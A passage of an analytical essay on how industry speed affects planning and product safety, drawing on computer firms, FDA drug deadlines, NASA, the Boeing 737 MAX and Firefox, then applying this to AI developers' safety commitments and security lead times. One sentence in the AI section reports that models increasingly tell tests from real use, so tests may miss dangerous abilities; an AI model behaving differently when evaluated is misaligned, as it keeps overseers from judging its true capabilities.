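Each firm also had a routine for the changeover. At Midas, senior engineers began designing the next version while the current one was going into production. The other engineers worked on small projects for six months and then joined them. With regular dates, managers have repeated chances to abandon a plan that no longer makes sense, and staff know when they will be free for other work. Saturn had no such routine, and two of its projects had been running for fifteen years because managers had no formal way to stop them.

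Midas once broke its schedule to release an extra product in response to a competitor. The product took so many people that it delayed the main one, salespeople struggled to explain the difference between the two, and sales of the main product suffered. The managers vowed never to do it again. But Cruising was considering shortening its interval to nine months to keep up with its rivals. A fixed schedule can stop a company from reacting to every move by a competitor, but competition can still shorten the schedule.

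### How much the computer cases prove

Brown and Eisenhardt's result comes partly from how they defined success. They counted a firm as successful if it kept to its schedule, so the successful firms were likely to have regular schedules. Like the measure of competitive aggressiveness, this standard counts against a firm that delays a product to make it safe. The interviewees also both rated the projects and described how their firms worked. People may call the same loose arrangement creative freedom at a thriving company and chaos at a struggling one.

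NewWave is hard to explain in this way. Its staff rated their unit's performance at 9 out of 10, the highest rating at the six firms, yet they described the confusion around them in detail. The unit later lost money, and its sales grew much less than it had expected. In this case, the way the firm worked predicted its later results better than its reputation at the time did.

According to a footnote, the three units that Brown and Eisenhardt left out managed current projects in the same way as the best firms, but did little to probe the future and had no routine for moving between products. Clear priorities may therefore be enough to avoid the worst results, while probes and time pacing distinguish the best firms from the average ones. This is only a tentative reading, because each group had only three firms.

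All nine units were in the same fast industry, so comparing them cannot show whether these practices suit fast industries in particular or are good management anywhere. However, Brown and Eisenhardt report that Wanderer's step-by-step procedures worked well in sister units whose markets changed more gradually. The published firm names are pseudonyms, so outsiders cannot trace what later happened to the firms.

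### How much structure suits an unpredictable market?

The differences between Saturn, NewWave and the successful firms suggest that a company can have too many rules or too few, but six cases cannot show where the best balance lies. *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) investigates this with a computer simulation. It defines structure as anything that constrains what people in an organisation do. For example, the clothing company Liz Claiborne had rules that each season's line should contain four to seven groups of designs and that sizes should be the same across styles.

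Rules like these let a company act quickly, cheaply and with few mistakes, but they narrow the range of opportunities it can take. A company with fewer rules can improvise and pursue more varied opportunities, but improvising takes more of its managers' attention and leads to more errors. Performance should therefore rise as a company adds structure and fall once it has too much. Earlier studies had not established whether this curve has a broad, flat top, where many amounts of structure work about equally well, or a narrow peak, where slightly too much or too little structure lowers performance sharply.

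In the simulation, as the market becomes less predictable, the best amount of structure falls and the range of amounts that work well narrows. Too little structure does more harm than too much. Davis and colleagues conclude that a company should err on the side of too much, and that new companies should add structure quickly in every kind of market. Combining a few simple rules with improvisation works in many markets and is essential in some.

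Davis and colleagues treat unpredictability separately from velocity, and unpredictability, rather than velocity, lowers the best amount of structure and narrows the range that works well. A company in a fast but steady industry, like the microprocessor business Fine described, might therefore be able to keep more of its rules than one in a slower industry that often changes direction.

This simulation builds on the theory that came out of the case studies, so it can show what follows from that theory but can't establish that the theory is true. Some evidence from real companies supports the simulation's results. Davis and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Eisenhardt and Tabrizi, who found that detailed planning worked better for developing products in the stable mainframe business, while building prototypes and improvising worked better in personal computers. That comparison provides some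 of the evidence from slower markets that the 1997 cases lacked.

### Complex and focused views of the business

A larger study, *Strategic schemas, strategic flexibility, and firm performance* (Nadkarni and Narayanan, 2007), compared how managers think in fast and slow industries, using a sample of 225 firms in 14 industries. A strategic schema is the set of beliefs that managers use to make sense of their business. A complex schema covers many factors, while a focused one centres on a few core ideas. In fast industries, complex schemas were associated with greater flexibility and success. In slow industries, focused schemas helped companies persist with a strategy, which improved their performance.

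This fits with the computer firms' use of varied probes, because managers who consider many factors are more likely to notice an unexpected change. It also fits Judge and Spitzfaden's findings on biotechnology executives. The larger sample makes it less likely that a few unusual firms produced the result, but it does not show whether complex thinking leads to success or successful companies have the resources to explore more ideas.

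In another 2007 paper, Nadkarni and Narayanan questioned the usual view that an industry's speed shapes its companies. They argued that companies' shared assumptions mainly drive that speed. For instance, if every company expects its rivals to release a product within months, each will hurry, and the industry will become as fast as they expected. If they are right, some practices that help a company cope with a fast industry may also help keep the industry fast.

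### Does formal planning still pay?

Eisenhardt's later summary for managers, *Strategy as Strategic Decision Making* (MIT Sloan Management Review), criticises traditional approaches for overestimating how well executives can predict which markets and positions will last. An earlier study, Fredrickson and Mitchell's *Strategic Decision Processes* (1984), found that among 27 firms in the unstable sawmill industry, those with more exhaustive decision processes performed worse. Fredrickson found the opposite among paint makers, whose industry was stable.

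The sawmill result seems to conflict with the finding that successful computer firms used more information and considered more alternatives. Eisenhardt replied that a team can be thorough in some ways and not others. The fast teams considered many options but analysed each one briefly, and they concentrated on advice from the best sources. This plausibly reconciles the results, although it rests on eight firms. The industries also differ, since sawmills face unstable markets but do not replace their products every year or two. Like the simulation, the sawmill study may be better evidence about unpredictability than about speed.

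Formal planning usually means a regular procedure for setting long-term goals and choosing a strategy. Studies have not established whether it improves performance in fast industries. In *Strategic Planning Research*, Wolf and Floyd (2013) reviewed 117 articles from three decades and judged the evidence inconclusive on whether planning improves performance, and particularly on whether the effect depends on a company's environment. Among earlier meta-analyses, which pool the results of separate studies, Boyd (1991) found an effect that was extremely weak at best, and Miller and Cardinal (1994) found a positive but modest relationship.

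One reason for the disagreement is that researchers have counted different activities as planning. In *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994) studied 113 large American manufacturers. Seventy said they regularly wrote a formal plan and 43 said they did not, and the two groups earned similar returns. Differences appeared when the researchers separated strategic plans, which allocate resources over the long term, from plans that were mostly budgets and financial projections.

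| Type of planning | Companies | Average return on capital, 1977–1981 | Still independent in 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic, for the whole company | 24 | 12.0% | 67% |
| Strategic, by division only | 37 | 11.2% | 70% |
| Financial, for the whole company | 34 | 10.5% | 39% |
| Financial, by division only | 11 | 9.2% | 55% |
| No long-term plans | 7 | 13.2% | 29% |

The high return in the last row depends on one very profitable company, without which the average falls to 10.4 percent. The difference in survival is larger than the difference in returns. About 69 percent of the strategic planners were still independent in 1991, compared with about 40 percent of the others, which is somewhat less than the doubling that Capon and colleagues describe. Well-run companies may also both plan better and survive longer. The researchers found no sign that the results depended on a company's industry,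 but with only 113 companies across many industries, they could easily have missed a difference between fast and slow industries.

Brews and Hunt (1999), in *Learning to Plan and Planning to Learn*, tested more directly whether instability changes the value of planning. Across 656 firms, formal planning was associated with better performance in both stable and unstable environments, although firms in unstable environments had plans that were easier to change. The benefit appeared only after a firm had been planning formally for at least four years, in which time Cruising would have replaced each of its products four times.

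## Did safety suffer in other industries that sped up?

The computer firms' planning practices kept products on schedule, but a company can meet every deadline and still sell a dangerous product. Evidence on whether rushing makes products less safe comes mainly from other fields, including drug regulation, space exploration and aviation. Researchers have also proposed three explanations of why a company in a hurry might give safety work less priority, though each is only partly about the speed of the industry.

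### Drift towards the limits of safe work

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argued that major accidents usually follow a gradual drift, though they often look like a coincidence of several independent mistakes. Work has to stay within three limits. If it costs too much, the company fails. If it takes too much effort, the staff can't cope, and if it strays too far from sound practice, someone gets hurt. Managers push for lower costs and workers look for easier ways to do the job, and both pressures move the work towards the third limit. Safety campaigns counteract this drift only while they continue.

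One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing 193 people. People in different departments and firms had made decisions about loading, passenger numbers, docking, crew hours and the timetable, each trying to keep costs down. None of them could see how the decisions combined. Having several safeguards can make this worse, because breaking one has no visible effect and staff get used to working without it.

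Cost pressure can cause this drift even when technology isn't changing. When technology changes rapidly, people also no longer know where the limit is. Rasmussen observed that technology was changing much faster than management, and that law lagged even further behind. American regulators typically needed six to ten years to write detailed safety rules. In shipping, designers and shipyards kept relying on established practice while the ships changed.

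Rasmussen worked backwards from accidents, so the theory cannot show how many companies faced the same pressures without drifting. It does imply that widening the safety margin may achieve little, because people adapt and use up the extra room. Rasmussen therefore recommended making the limit visible and letting people practise working near it.

### Why prevention loses out

*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) draws on more than a dozen case studies of companies trying to improve how they worked. A team that falls behind can work longer hours or improve its methods. Better methods raise the output of every later hour, but output drops while the team develops them. The team therefore works longer hours, and when it can't add more hours, it skips maintenance, training and documentation.

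When a team falls behind and skips maintenance, output rises at first because the equipment doesn't break down immediately. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a grace period. When the breakdowns start, the team falls further behind and has even less time for prevention. Repenning and Sterman call this cycle the capability trap.

Managers who put staff under pressure tend to overestimate how much it helps. Suppose a team needs six more hours of work per person each week. Under pressure, people find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by quietly dropping improvement work. The manager sees six extra hours and credits pressure with three times its true benefit. Staff also learn to hide problems, and engineers at one company called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club".

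The trap can form in any industry, but it is harder to escape in one that changes quickly. Improving a complex process such as product development can take several years, and the gains fade sooner where products and staff change quickly. Repenning and Sterman studied productivity and quality more than accidents. Their argument may apply even more strongly to rare disasters, because successful prevention is harder to observe there than in a factory, where the defect rate falls.

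### Work that money cannot hurry

A company that is short of time might try to spend more, but Dierickx and Cool (1989), in *Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, explain why this often fails. Know-how, trust and reputation build up like water in a bathtub. A company can open the tap wider at any moment, but the tub still takes time to fill. Some assets also have "time-compression diseconomies", meaning that doubling the spending and halving the time produces less. Their examples include crash research programmes and one-year business degrees, whose students learn less than those on two-year degrees even if every other input doubles.

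Suppose a team's know-how grows each year by the square root of that year's spending in millions of dollars. Spending $1 million a year for two years yields two units of know-how, while spending $2 million in a single year yields only about 1.4. Getting two units in one year would take $4 million, twice the total cost of the slower programme. *The Timing of Resource Development and Sustainable Competitive Advantage*, a later formal model, derives the same pattern from diminishing returns to effort.

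Dierickx and Cool say that many assets do not behave this way, and safety measures also differ in this respect. A company can quickly add guards or computers, but it cannot complete a two-year drug trial in one year by enrolling twice as many patients, because side effects that take two years to appear will not have appeared yet. When a safety measure needs a fixed amount of time, a fast industry can leave too little time for it, however much the company spends.

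### Drugs approved just before a deadline

American drug regulation offers a rare chance to study time pressure, because the pressure began on a known date. Before 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no deadline for reviewing a new drug. A law that year let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff, and in return required it to decide 90% of applications on time. The limit was six months for the most important drugs and twelve months for the rest. The twelve-month limit was cut to ten in 1997.

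The deadlines affected the timing of FDA drug approvals. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month limit, an important drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen about twelvefold. There was no such peak before the law. For other drugs, the approval rate peaked in the twelfth month, then in the tenth after the deadline moved from twelve months to ten.

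There is much more dispute about whether the hurried approvals were less safe. In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* that 14 percent of drugs approved just before the deadline later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. The FDA said it could not reproduce the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, and an FDA official added that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline.

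Carpenter corrected the data that summer. He admitted missing "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 percent of 88 deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others. That is about 13 drugs and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful could change the result noticeably. The 88 deadline drugs are also only 28 percent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with the official's "vast majority". The two sides were evidently counting approvals differently.

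The 2012 study used 337 drugs and allowed for differences between diseases and companies. For drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, the odds of a later black-box warning were 3.27 times as high, and the odds of a safety withdrawal 6.92 times as high. Records of advisory committee meetings suggested that reviewers had cut short the last stage, when they settle the warnings and plan how to manage a drug's risks. Carpenter and colleagues also point out that everyone can see a missed deadline, which could cost the agency its fees, whereas the harm from a poor decision is hard to measure and may take years to emerge.

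In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that this study contained clear errors and left out obvious confounding factors. When they corrected both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the 2008 study, so the agency had a stake in the outcome, though that does not make the criticism wrong. According to the professional society RAPS, FDA officials also examined more than 200 drugs and found that approval close to the deadline did not predict later safety problems. But only 11 of those drugs left the market for safety reasons and 30 received warnings, so the officials could have missed a real effect.

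*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) avoided part of this dispute by studying deadlines that no law had set. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.64 percent of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at month-ends and before national holidays. Asian regulators, for instance, approved more drugs before the Lunar New Year, while American and European regulators did not.

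Drugs approved in these rushes were no more novel than other drugs, but they had more reported side effects, including more deaths. The effect was larger in years when regulators had approved few drugs before December. Side-effect reports are an imperfect measure, because popular drugs get more of them. Cohen and colleagues also note that hurrying may benefit patients on balance if regulators are normally too cautious.

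These studies show clearly that deadlines bunch decisions together, but give weaker evidence that the bunched decisions are worse. They provide little evidence about fast industries, because drug companies typically spend five to ten years testing a product in people, and the hurry came only at the very end, from a calendar deadline. A process can also be shortened without being rushed. Since 2012 the FDA has given the makers of some promising drugs more frequent advice during testing. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2024) that this shortened late-stage development with no detectable loss of safety.

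### NASA's "faster, better, cheaper" missions

Daniel Goldin, who became head of NASA in 1992, wanted many small spacecraft instead of a few large ones. Staff called the policy "faster, better, cheaper". Its best-known success was Mars Pathfinder, which landed a small rover in July 1997 for about $265 million. NASA had spent about $1 billion on the two Viking missions to Mars in the 1970s, when a dollar bought much more.

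In *Faster, Better, Cheaper* (2001), Howard McCurdy counted sixteen such missions. Ten succeeded and six failed. Nine of the first ten to fly succeeded; the exception was Lewis, an Earth-observing satellite that spun out of control in 1997. Four of the next five failed, all in 1999. The sixth failure was Clark, which NASA cancelled before launch.

The losses at Mars had simple technical causes. Mars Climate Orbiter flew too close to the planet because one piece of ground software produced thruster data in pounds of force and another read it as newtons. Navigators had noticed that the spacecraft's path looked odd but did not pursue this through formal channels. Mars Polar Lander most likely shut off its engines about 40 metres above the surface, after the jolt of its unfolding legs triggered the sensors that detect a landing. Investigators could only infer this, because the team had saved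 money by leaving out the equipment to transmit data during the descent.

NASA asked a team led by Thomas Young, a retired aerospace executive, to find out why nobody had caught such errors. The team concluded in March 2000 that the two missions had been underfunded by at least 30 percent. NASA had tried to build both for about what it had spent on Pathfinder alone. The scientific goals, the budget and the rocket were all fixed, and so was the launch date, because Earth and Mars line up well only about every 26 months. Managers could adjust only their safety margin, and they used it up by skipping reviews and hiring too few people.

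Rasmussen's theory predicts this sequence. Each success persuaded managers that they could do the next mission with less, and they learned where the limit was when missions failed. But no competitor was threatening NASA, and the technology of planetary probes was not changing especially quickly. The agency had chosen its own cost targets. Young's team considered the policy sound if managers applied it properly. Losing six of sixteen cheap missions may even have been reasonable, since the other ten worked and nobody was on board.

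### The Boeing 737 MAX

Few products change as slowly as commercial aircraft. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967. In December 2010 Boeing's rival Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its short-haul jet with more efficient engines. In early 2011 Boeing's chief executive still expected to replace the 737 with an entirely new design. That July, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within six weeks Boeing's board approved another update of the 737, the MAX.

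The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It acted on readings from a single sensor, and the pilots' manual did not mention the software. In October 2018, seventeen months after the first delivery, a faulty reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. In March 2019 the same thing happened to an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157.

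A US House committee investigated the Boeing 737 MAX for eighteen months. Its September 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, lists pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo first among its findings. Boeing managers had put a countdown clock in a conference room. Among Boeing employees who certified designs on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, 39 percent of those who responded to a 2016 company survey reported undue pressure.

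Yet the schedule was not short by industry standards. The MAX took almost six years from approval to first delivery, compared with about four for the previous version of the 737. Cost seems to have mattered at least as much as time. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training, and had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if they did. Fully describing MCAS to the regulator might have put that promise at risk. The House committee also blamed weak oversight and a habit of concealing problems. The rival's launch determined what Boeing would build and when, but it did not by itself cause Boeing to rely on one sensor.

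When a safety fix takes a long time, another accident can happen before it is ready, as the second MAX crash did. Boeing knew soon after the first crash that MCAS had played a part, and began to change the software. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that without a correction there could be about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came 132 days after the first, and the corrected MAX did not return to service in the United States until late 2020.

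### Firefox moves to six-week releases

Web browsers are a much better example of a fast industry. In 2010, Google began releasing a new version of its Chrome browser every six weeks. Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, adopted its rival's six-week schedule in 2011. Major versions of Firefox had previously come out about a year or more apart, so Mozilla's developers now had far less time to test each one.

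Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared Firefox versions from before and after Mozilla sped up its releases, using the project's public bug list and crash reports that the browser sent to Mozilla. Users did not report significantly more bugs after release under the new schedule. Developers fixed bugs faster but fixed a smaller share of them. The newer versions also tended to crash sooner after a user opened them.

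The comparison covers only one product over about two years, and the browser changed in many other ways during that time. A before-and-after study also can't rule out that Mozilla's developers were improving anyway. A study of testing at Mozilla by Mäntylä and colleagues suggests that the change left Mozilla with fewer testers, who covered a narrower range of features.

*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) offers a better comparison for security, between two versions of Firefox. From 2012, Mozilla also offered schools and companies a slow version, keeping each release for about a year and changing it only to fix faults. The two versions shared most of their code and had the same developers, so the main difference was how often new features arrived. Researchers found no more vulnerabilities in the fast version than in the slow one, which suggests that adding features faster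 did not make Firefox less secure.

Clark and colleagues suggest that attackers need time to study new code, so frequent changes keep them from catching up. If so, the result may not apply to ordinary accidents, such as those caused by a design fault in an aircraft, which can happen without anyone studying the system first. A low count of known vulnerabilities also doesn't prove that few exist, since people may not have searched the newest code for long.

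How Mozilla organised the releases probably mattered as much as how often they came. New code spent about six weeks in each of several test versions, with a larger audience at each stage. It had therefore been used for months before it reached most users, even though a release came out every six weeks. Like the computer firms that used time pacing, Mozilla fixed the release dates and let the contents vary. Developers had little reason to force through a feature that wasn't ready, because the next release was at most six weeks away, whereas NASA's engineers would have had to wait 26 months for their next chance.

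### Speed and stability across software teams

Firefox is a single product, but a research programme called DORA, now part of Google Cloud, has surveyed software teams for more than a decade about how often they release changes and how often those changes cause a failure that needs immediate repair. It has usually found that fast teams also tend to be stable. In the 2024 survey, the fastest group, which could release at any time, reported that about 5 percent of changes failed. The slowest group, which released at most once a month, reported 40 percent.

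The groups in between do not fit this pattern. Teams that released between daily and weekly reported a failure rate of 20 percent, while those that released between weekly and monthly reported 10 percent. All the figures are the teams' own estimates, and good engineers and good automated tests can make a team both fast and stable even if neither speed nor stability causes the other. The survey suggests that speed and stability can go together, but it does not show that speeding up makes a team stable.

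Speeding up only one part of the work can make software delivery less stable, as DORA's findings on AI coding tools show. In 2024, greater use of these tools was associated with slightly slower and clearly less stable delivery. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, it was associated with faster but still less stable delivery. DORA's researchers suspect that the tools encourage developers to release larger batches of code at once, which are harder to check and undo. In Repenning and Sterman's terms, these teams increased their output before improving their ability to catch mistakes.

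### Which mistakes a fast organisation can afford

Of the four main cases, Firefox was in the fastest-changing industry and had the best safety outcome. The other three faced different kinds of pressure, and their mistakes took longer to appear or were harder to undo.

| Case | Main source of hurry | When errors showed | Could anyone undo them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approvals | Review deadlines and year-ends | Often years later | The regulator could withdraw a drug, but not reverse the harm |
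| NASA's Mars missions | Fixed budget and launch date | On arrival at Mars | No |
| Boeing 737 MAX | A rival's new aircraft | Seventeen months after first delivery | Only by grounding the fleet |
| Firefox | A rival's release schedule in a fast industry | Crashes at once, security flaws later | Usually, with an update |

Four cases are too few to establish a general rule, and researchers study disasters such as the MAX because they were disasters. But the comparison suggests that speed is tolerable when errors show quickly, when the organisation can reverse them easily, and when each one affects few people. Software companies do not always meet these conditions. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers' Windows computers at once, without first releasing it to smaller groups, as Firefox did. The error showed immediately, and the company withdrew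 the update in 78 minutes. By then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand.

An organisation can create some of these conditions for itself, as Mozilla did with its test versions and as NASA failed to do when it left out the lander's transmitter. This works best for common faults. If a fault occurs once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has only about a 10 percent chance of revealing it, while a million uses will almost certainly reveal it. Waiting for a million uses is acceptable if the fault only crashes a browser, but if it can kill hundreds of people, the organisation has to find it before release, by analysis or by tests designed to provoke it. That work is slow, and organisations tend to cut it when they face a deadline or a rival's launch.

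## What does this research predict for AI developers?

A developer can estimate how exposed it is to this problem by dividing a safeguard's lead time by the interval between model generations. The result is the number of generations that arrive before the safeguard is ready. During a twelve-month lead time, two generations arrive if they come every six months, and four if they come every three.

The ratio also shows how far a developer falls behind its rivals by waiting. A developer that holds back its models until the safeguard works waits twelve months at either pace, but its rivals release two generations in that time at the slower pace and four at the faster one. If each generation is a similar improvement, keeping a promise to wait puts a developer further behind as the industry speeds up.

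### Lead times in practice

Security against foreign governments takes especially long to put in place. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for Security Level 5 (SL5), which is protection that could plausibly stop an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. The task force behind the draft, a nonprofit that works with security staff from AI developers, wants developers to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing special buildings and persuading chipmakers to design new security features.

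The 33 months from the draft's publication in March 2026 to the end of 2028 are enough for eleven generations at three-month intervals. The task force proposes doing the slow work in advance, so that a developer could switch to full protection within six months of deciding to. That would cut the delay after the decision to two generations, but the developer would have to pay early for buildings and chips that it might never need.

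These lead times are also long compared with some forecasts of AI progress. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models the period in which AI takes over AI research. At full speed, AI in this model takes 18 months to go from an automated coder to a system that surpasses human scientists in every field. A 33-month security project that began on the first day would finish 15 months too late. The paper takes its 18-month assumption from the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts have changed a good deal within a year.

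*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) compares the interval between important capability changes with the time needed to respond to them. A slow response does not by itself leave a model unprotected because, as the paper points out, existing restrictions may already cover what the model can do, and the developer can postpone deployment. Whether safety falls further behind also depends on the size of each change and on how much the safeguards improve. Postponing deployment helps less against theft, since a spy can steal an unreleased model.

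Lead times may also shrink. If AI speeds up safety work as much as it speeds up model development, L and T fall in proportion and their ratio stays the same. This is more plausible for software, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests, than for a building. Whether it happens also depends on how much effort goes into safety. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a developer at full speed uses half of its computing power for capability research and 5 percent for safety.

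### How long a commitment stays valid

Every commitment rests on assumptions, for example about what models can do or how a company can test them. Suppose that each new generation has the same probability p of upsetting one of these assumptions, whatever happened with earlier generations. A commitment that lasts H months has to survive H/T generations, and the chance that it survives all of them is

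(1 − p)^(H/T)

If each new generation has a 15 percent chance (p) of invalidating the assumptions behind a commitment, those assumptions have a 72 percent chance of holding for two years when generations come once a year, 52 percent when they come every six months, and 27 percent when they come every three. Nobody has measured p, so these figures are only an illustration. They also don't show how likely a company is to keep its commitment, since it can break one whose assumptions still hold or honour one whose assumptions have failed.

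The calculation assumes that small updates are as disruptive as large ones. A model released three months after its predecessor will usually have improved less than one released after a year, so p should fall as the interval gets shorter. The table shows how much this affects the result.

| New generation every | p stays at 15% | p falls to 10%, then 7% | p falls to 7.8%, then 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
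| 12 months | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| 6 months | 52% | 66% | 72% |
| 3 months | 27% | 56% | 72% |

In the last column, four quarterly models together are exactly as likely to upset an assumption as one yearly model, so faster releases no longer have an effect.

*Agreements Have a Clock* distinguishes danger that accumulates with each month a model is in use from danger that accumulates with each unit of capability a developer adds in training. If commitments fail mainly because capability grows, how long they last depends on how fast it grows, not on how many releases the developer divides that growth into. A developer that doubles its rate of progress then fits four years of the old progress into two, which lowers the chance that a two-year commitment survives from 72 to 52 percent. METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of progress has roughly doubled therefore matters more for this calculation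 than the number of Opus releases.

Even when each improvement is small, frequent releases can undermine safety rules that assume longer gaps between models. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a rule for detecting when AI has greatly accelerated a company's progress. The simplest version applies when models improve at least five times as fast as they did in a reference period and the latest two are at least three months apart. A company that released a model every ten weeks could never meet the second condition, however fast it progressed. Going by release dates, Claude Opus 4.1 could not have triggered this version either, because it came out only eleven weeks after Opus 4. The paper's solution is to compare each model with one released at least three months earlier.

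### Capability, evidence and effects

A developer also needs time to find out that an assumption has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act early may adopt measures that don't work, but those that wait for firm evidence may leave people unprotected.

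Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for the delay. The best models improve noticeably from month to month, while a major law usually takes years. Tests before release don't reliably predict what happens afterwards. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as other models on standard tests. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

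The *International AI Safety Report* also describes how a change in the technology's direction weakened the basis for some regulations. These regulations treat some models more strictly based on the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since found ways to make models more capable by using more computing power when the model answers a question, which these regulations don't count. This is an example of what McCarthy and colleagues call discontinuous change, and counting releases would not have revealed it.

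The evidence dilemma is mainly about governments, but developers face a similar choice, even though they know much more about their own models. According to Bengio and colleagues, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals, and there is little evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary safety measures work in the long term.

There may be more time than these comparisons suggest, because new AI abilities take time to change society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how quickly AI has effects. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. This argument builds on Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute,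 2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet.

Their argument is about how society adopts AI, and it applies to some safeguards more than others. Harms that require millions of people to change how they work, such as widespread job losses, will probably arrive at the pace of adoption. A thief who steals a model, or a criminal who uses one in an attack, does not have to wait for other organisations to adapt. The argument is less reassuring about a developer's own safety work, much of which is organisational change, such as hiring and vetting staff, agreeing on procedures and rebuilding facilities. If organisations generally change more slowly than AI does, L will fall more slowly than T.

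Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI can yet do open-ended research. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected them. If this limitation lasts, AI may speed up its own development less than tests with clear answers suggest, which would give safety planners more time. Kapoor and colleagues would still want slow organisations to speed up. They ask how to make testing faster in drug trials, and a developer could ask the same about its safeguards.

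### Five predictions

The research on fast industries leads to five predictions about AI developers. Some have much better support than others.

Developers will revise their safety frameworks at shorter and shorter intervals. Mendelson and Pillai found that electronics companies in faster segments reorganised more often, and each new generation of models gives a developer another reason to change its rules. The prediction fails if the intervals stay the same or lengthen while progress speeds up. Only substantive changes should count. *Silent Revision* (2026), which measures how developers change their frameworks, treats a renumbered list of capability levels as immaterial if the list's force and scope haven't changed. Shorter intervals would still be only weak evidence about the effect of speed, because companies often revise a new kind of document many times before they learn how to write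 it.

AI developers will replace promises that have distant deadlines with regular reports and goals they update as they go. The oil companies made a similar change after the 1970s, when they began planning fewer years ahead. Support for this prediction is mixed, since Nadkarni and colleagues found that executives in fast-changing industries looked about as far ahead as those in slow-changing ones. The prediction is wrong if the share of commitments with deadlines more than a year away stays the same or grows.

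When companies weaken their commitments, they will drop numbers and dates first. Unexpected events are more likely to make a company break a promise to complete a test every six months than a promise to test regularly. The oil companies' plans also lost detail as their forecasts became less reliable. If this is right, outsiders will have trouble holding companies to their word, because they need precise promises to do so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which scored sixteen companies on eight commitments, calls for future commitments to be clearly defined and publicly verifiable, but companies may drop commitments of that kind soonest.

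The opposite could also happen, because people would easily notice if a company removed a number. A company might instead keep the number and do the work less thoroughly, as Carpenter and colleagues suspected drug reviewers did close to a deadline. To test the prediction, researchers would need to check whether companies weaken precise commitments more often than vague ones. They would also have to count subtle changes, such as saying the company "may" update a document instead of "will". If companies weaken vague commitments just as often as precise ones, the prediction is wrong.

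Rules that apply only when a specified event happens, such as if-then commitments, will outlast long-term pledges of money, staff or computing power. These rules don't depend on a forecast. A resource pledge, by contrast, has to be met every month, and Repenning and Sterman showed why teams under pressure cut work whose benefits come later. A fair comparison must leave out rules whose triggering event hasn't happened yet, because those have required little of the company. The prediction is wrong if companies keep their resource pledges but rewrite their rules once the triggering event happens or looks close.

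Measures with long lead times, such as security against state attackers, will fall furthest behind schedule. Dierickx and Cool explained why spending more money often can't make up for lost time, and a long project is also exposed to more changes of priority. This prediction may already be coming true. According to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy research institute IAPS, operators are building AI data centres at an unprecedented rate, and these centres are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. But this describes the level of security and doesn't show that anyone has missed a deadline.

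A fair test would measure delay as a share of the planned time, because even a well-run three-year project can easily slip by more months than a three-month one. The prediction is wrong if long projects are proportionally no later than short ones. Vague targets will make this hard to check. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said the SL5 task force aimed to make SL5 possible within three years, by about May 2028. The 2026 draft gives "2028/2029", which could mean no delay or a delay of more than a year.

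### The case for the opposite prediction

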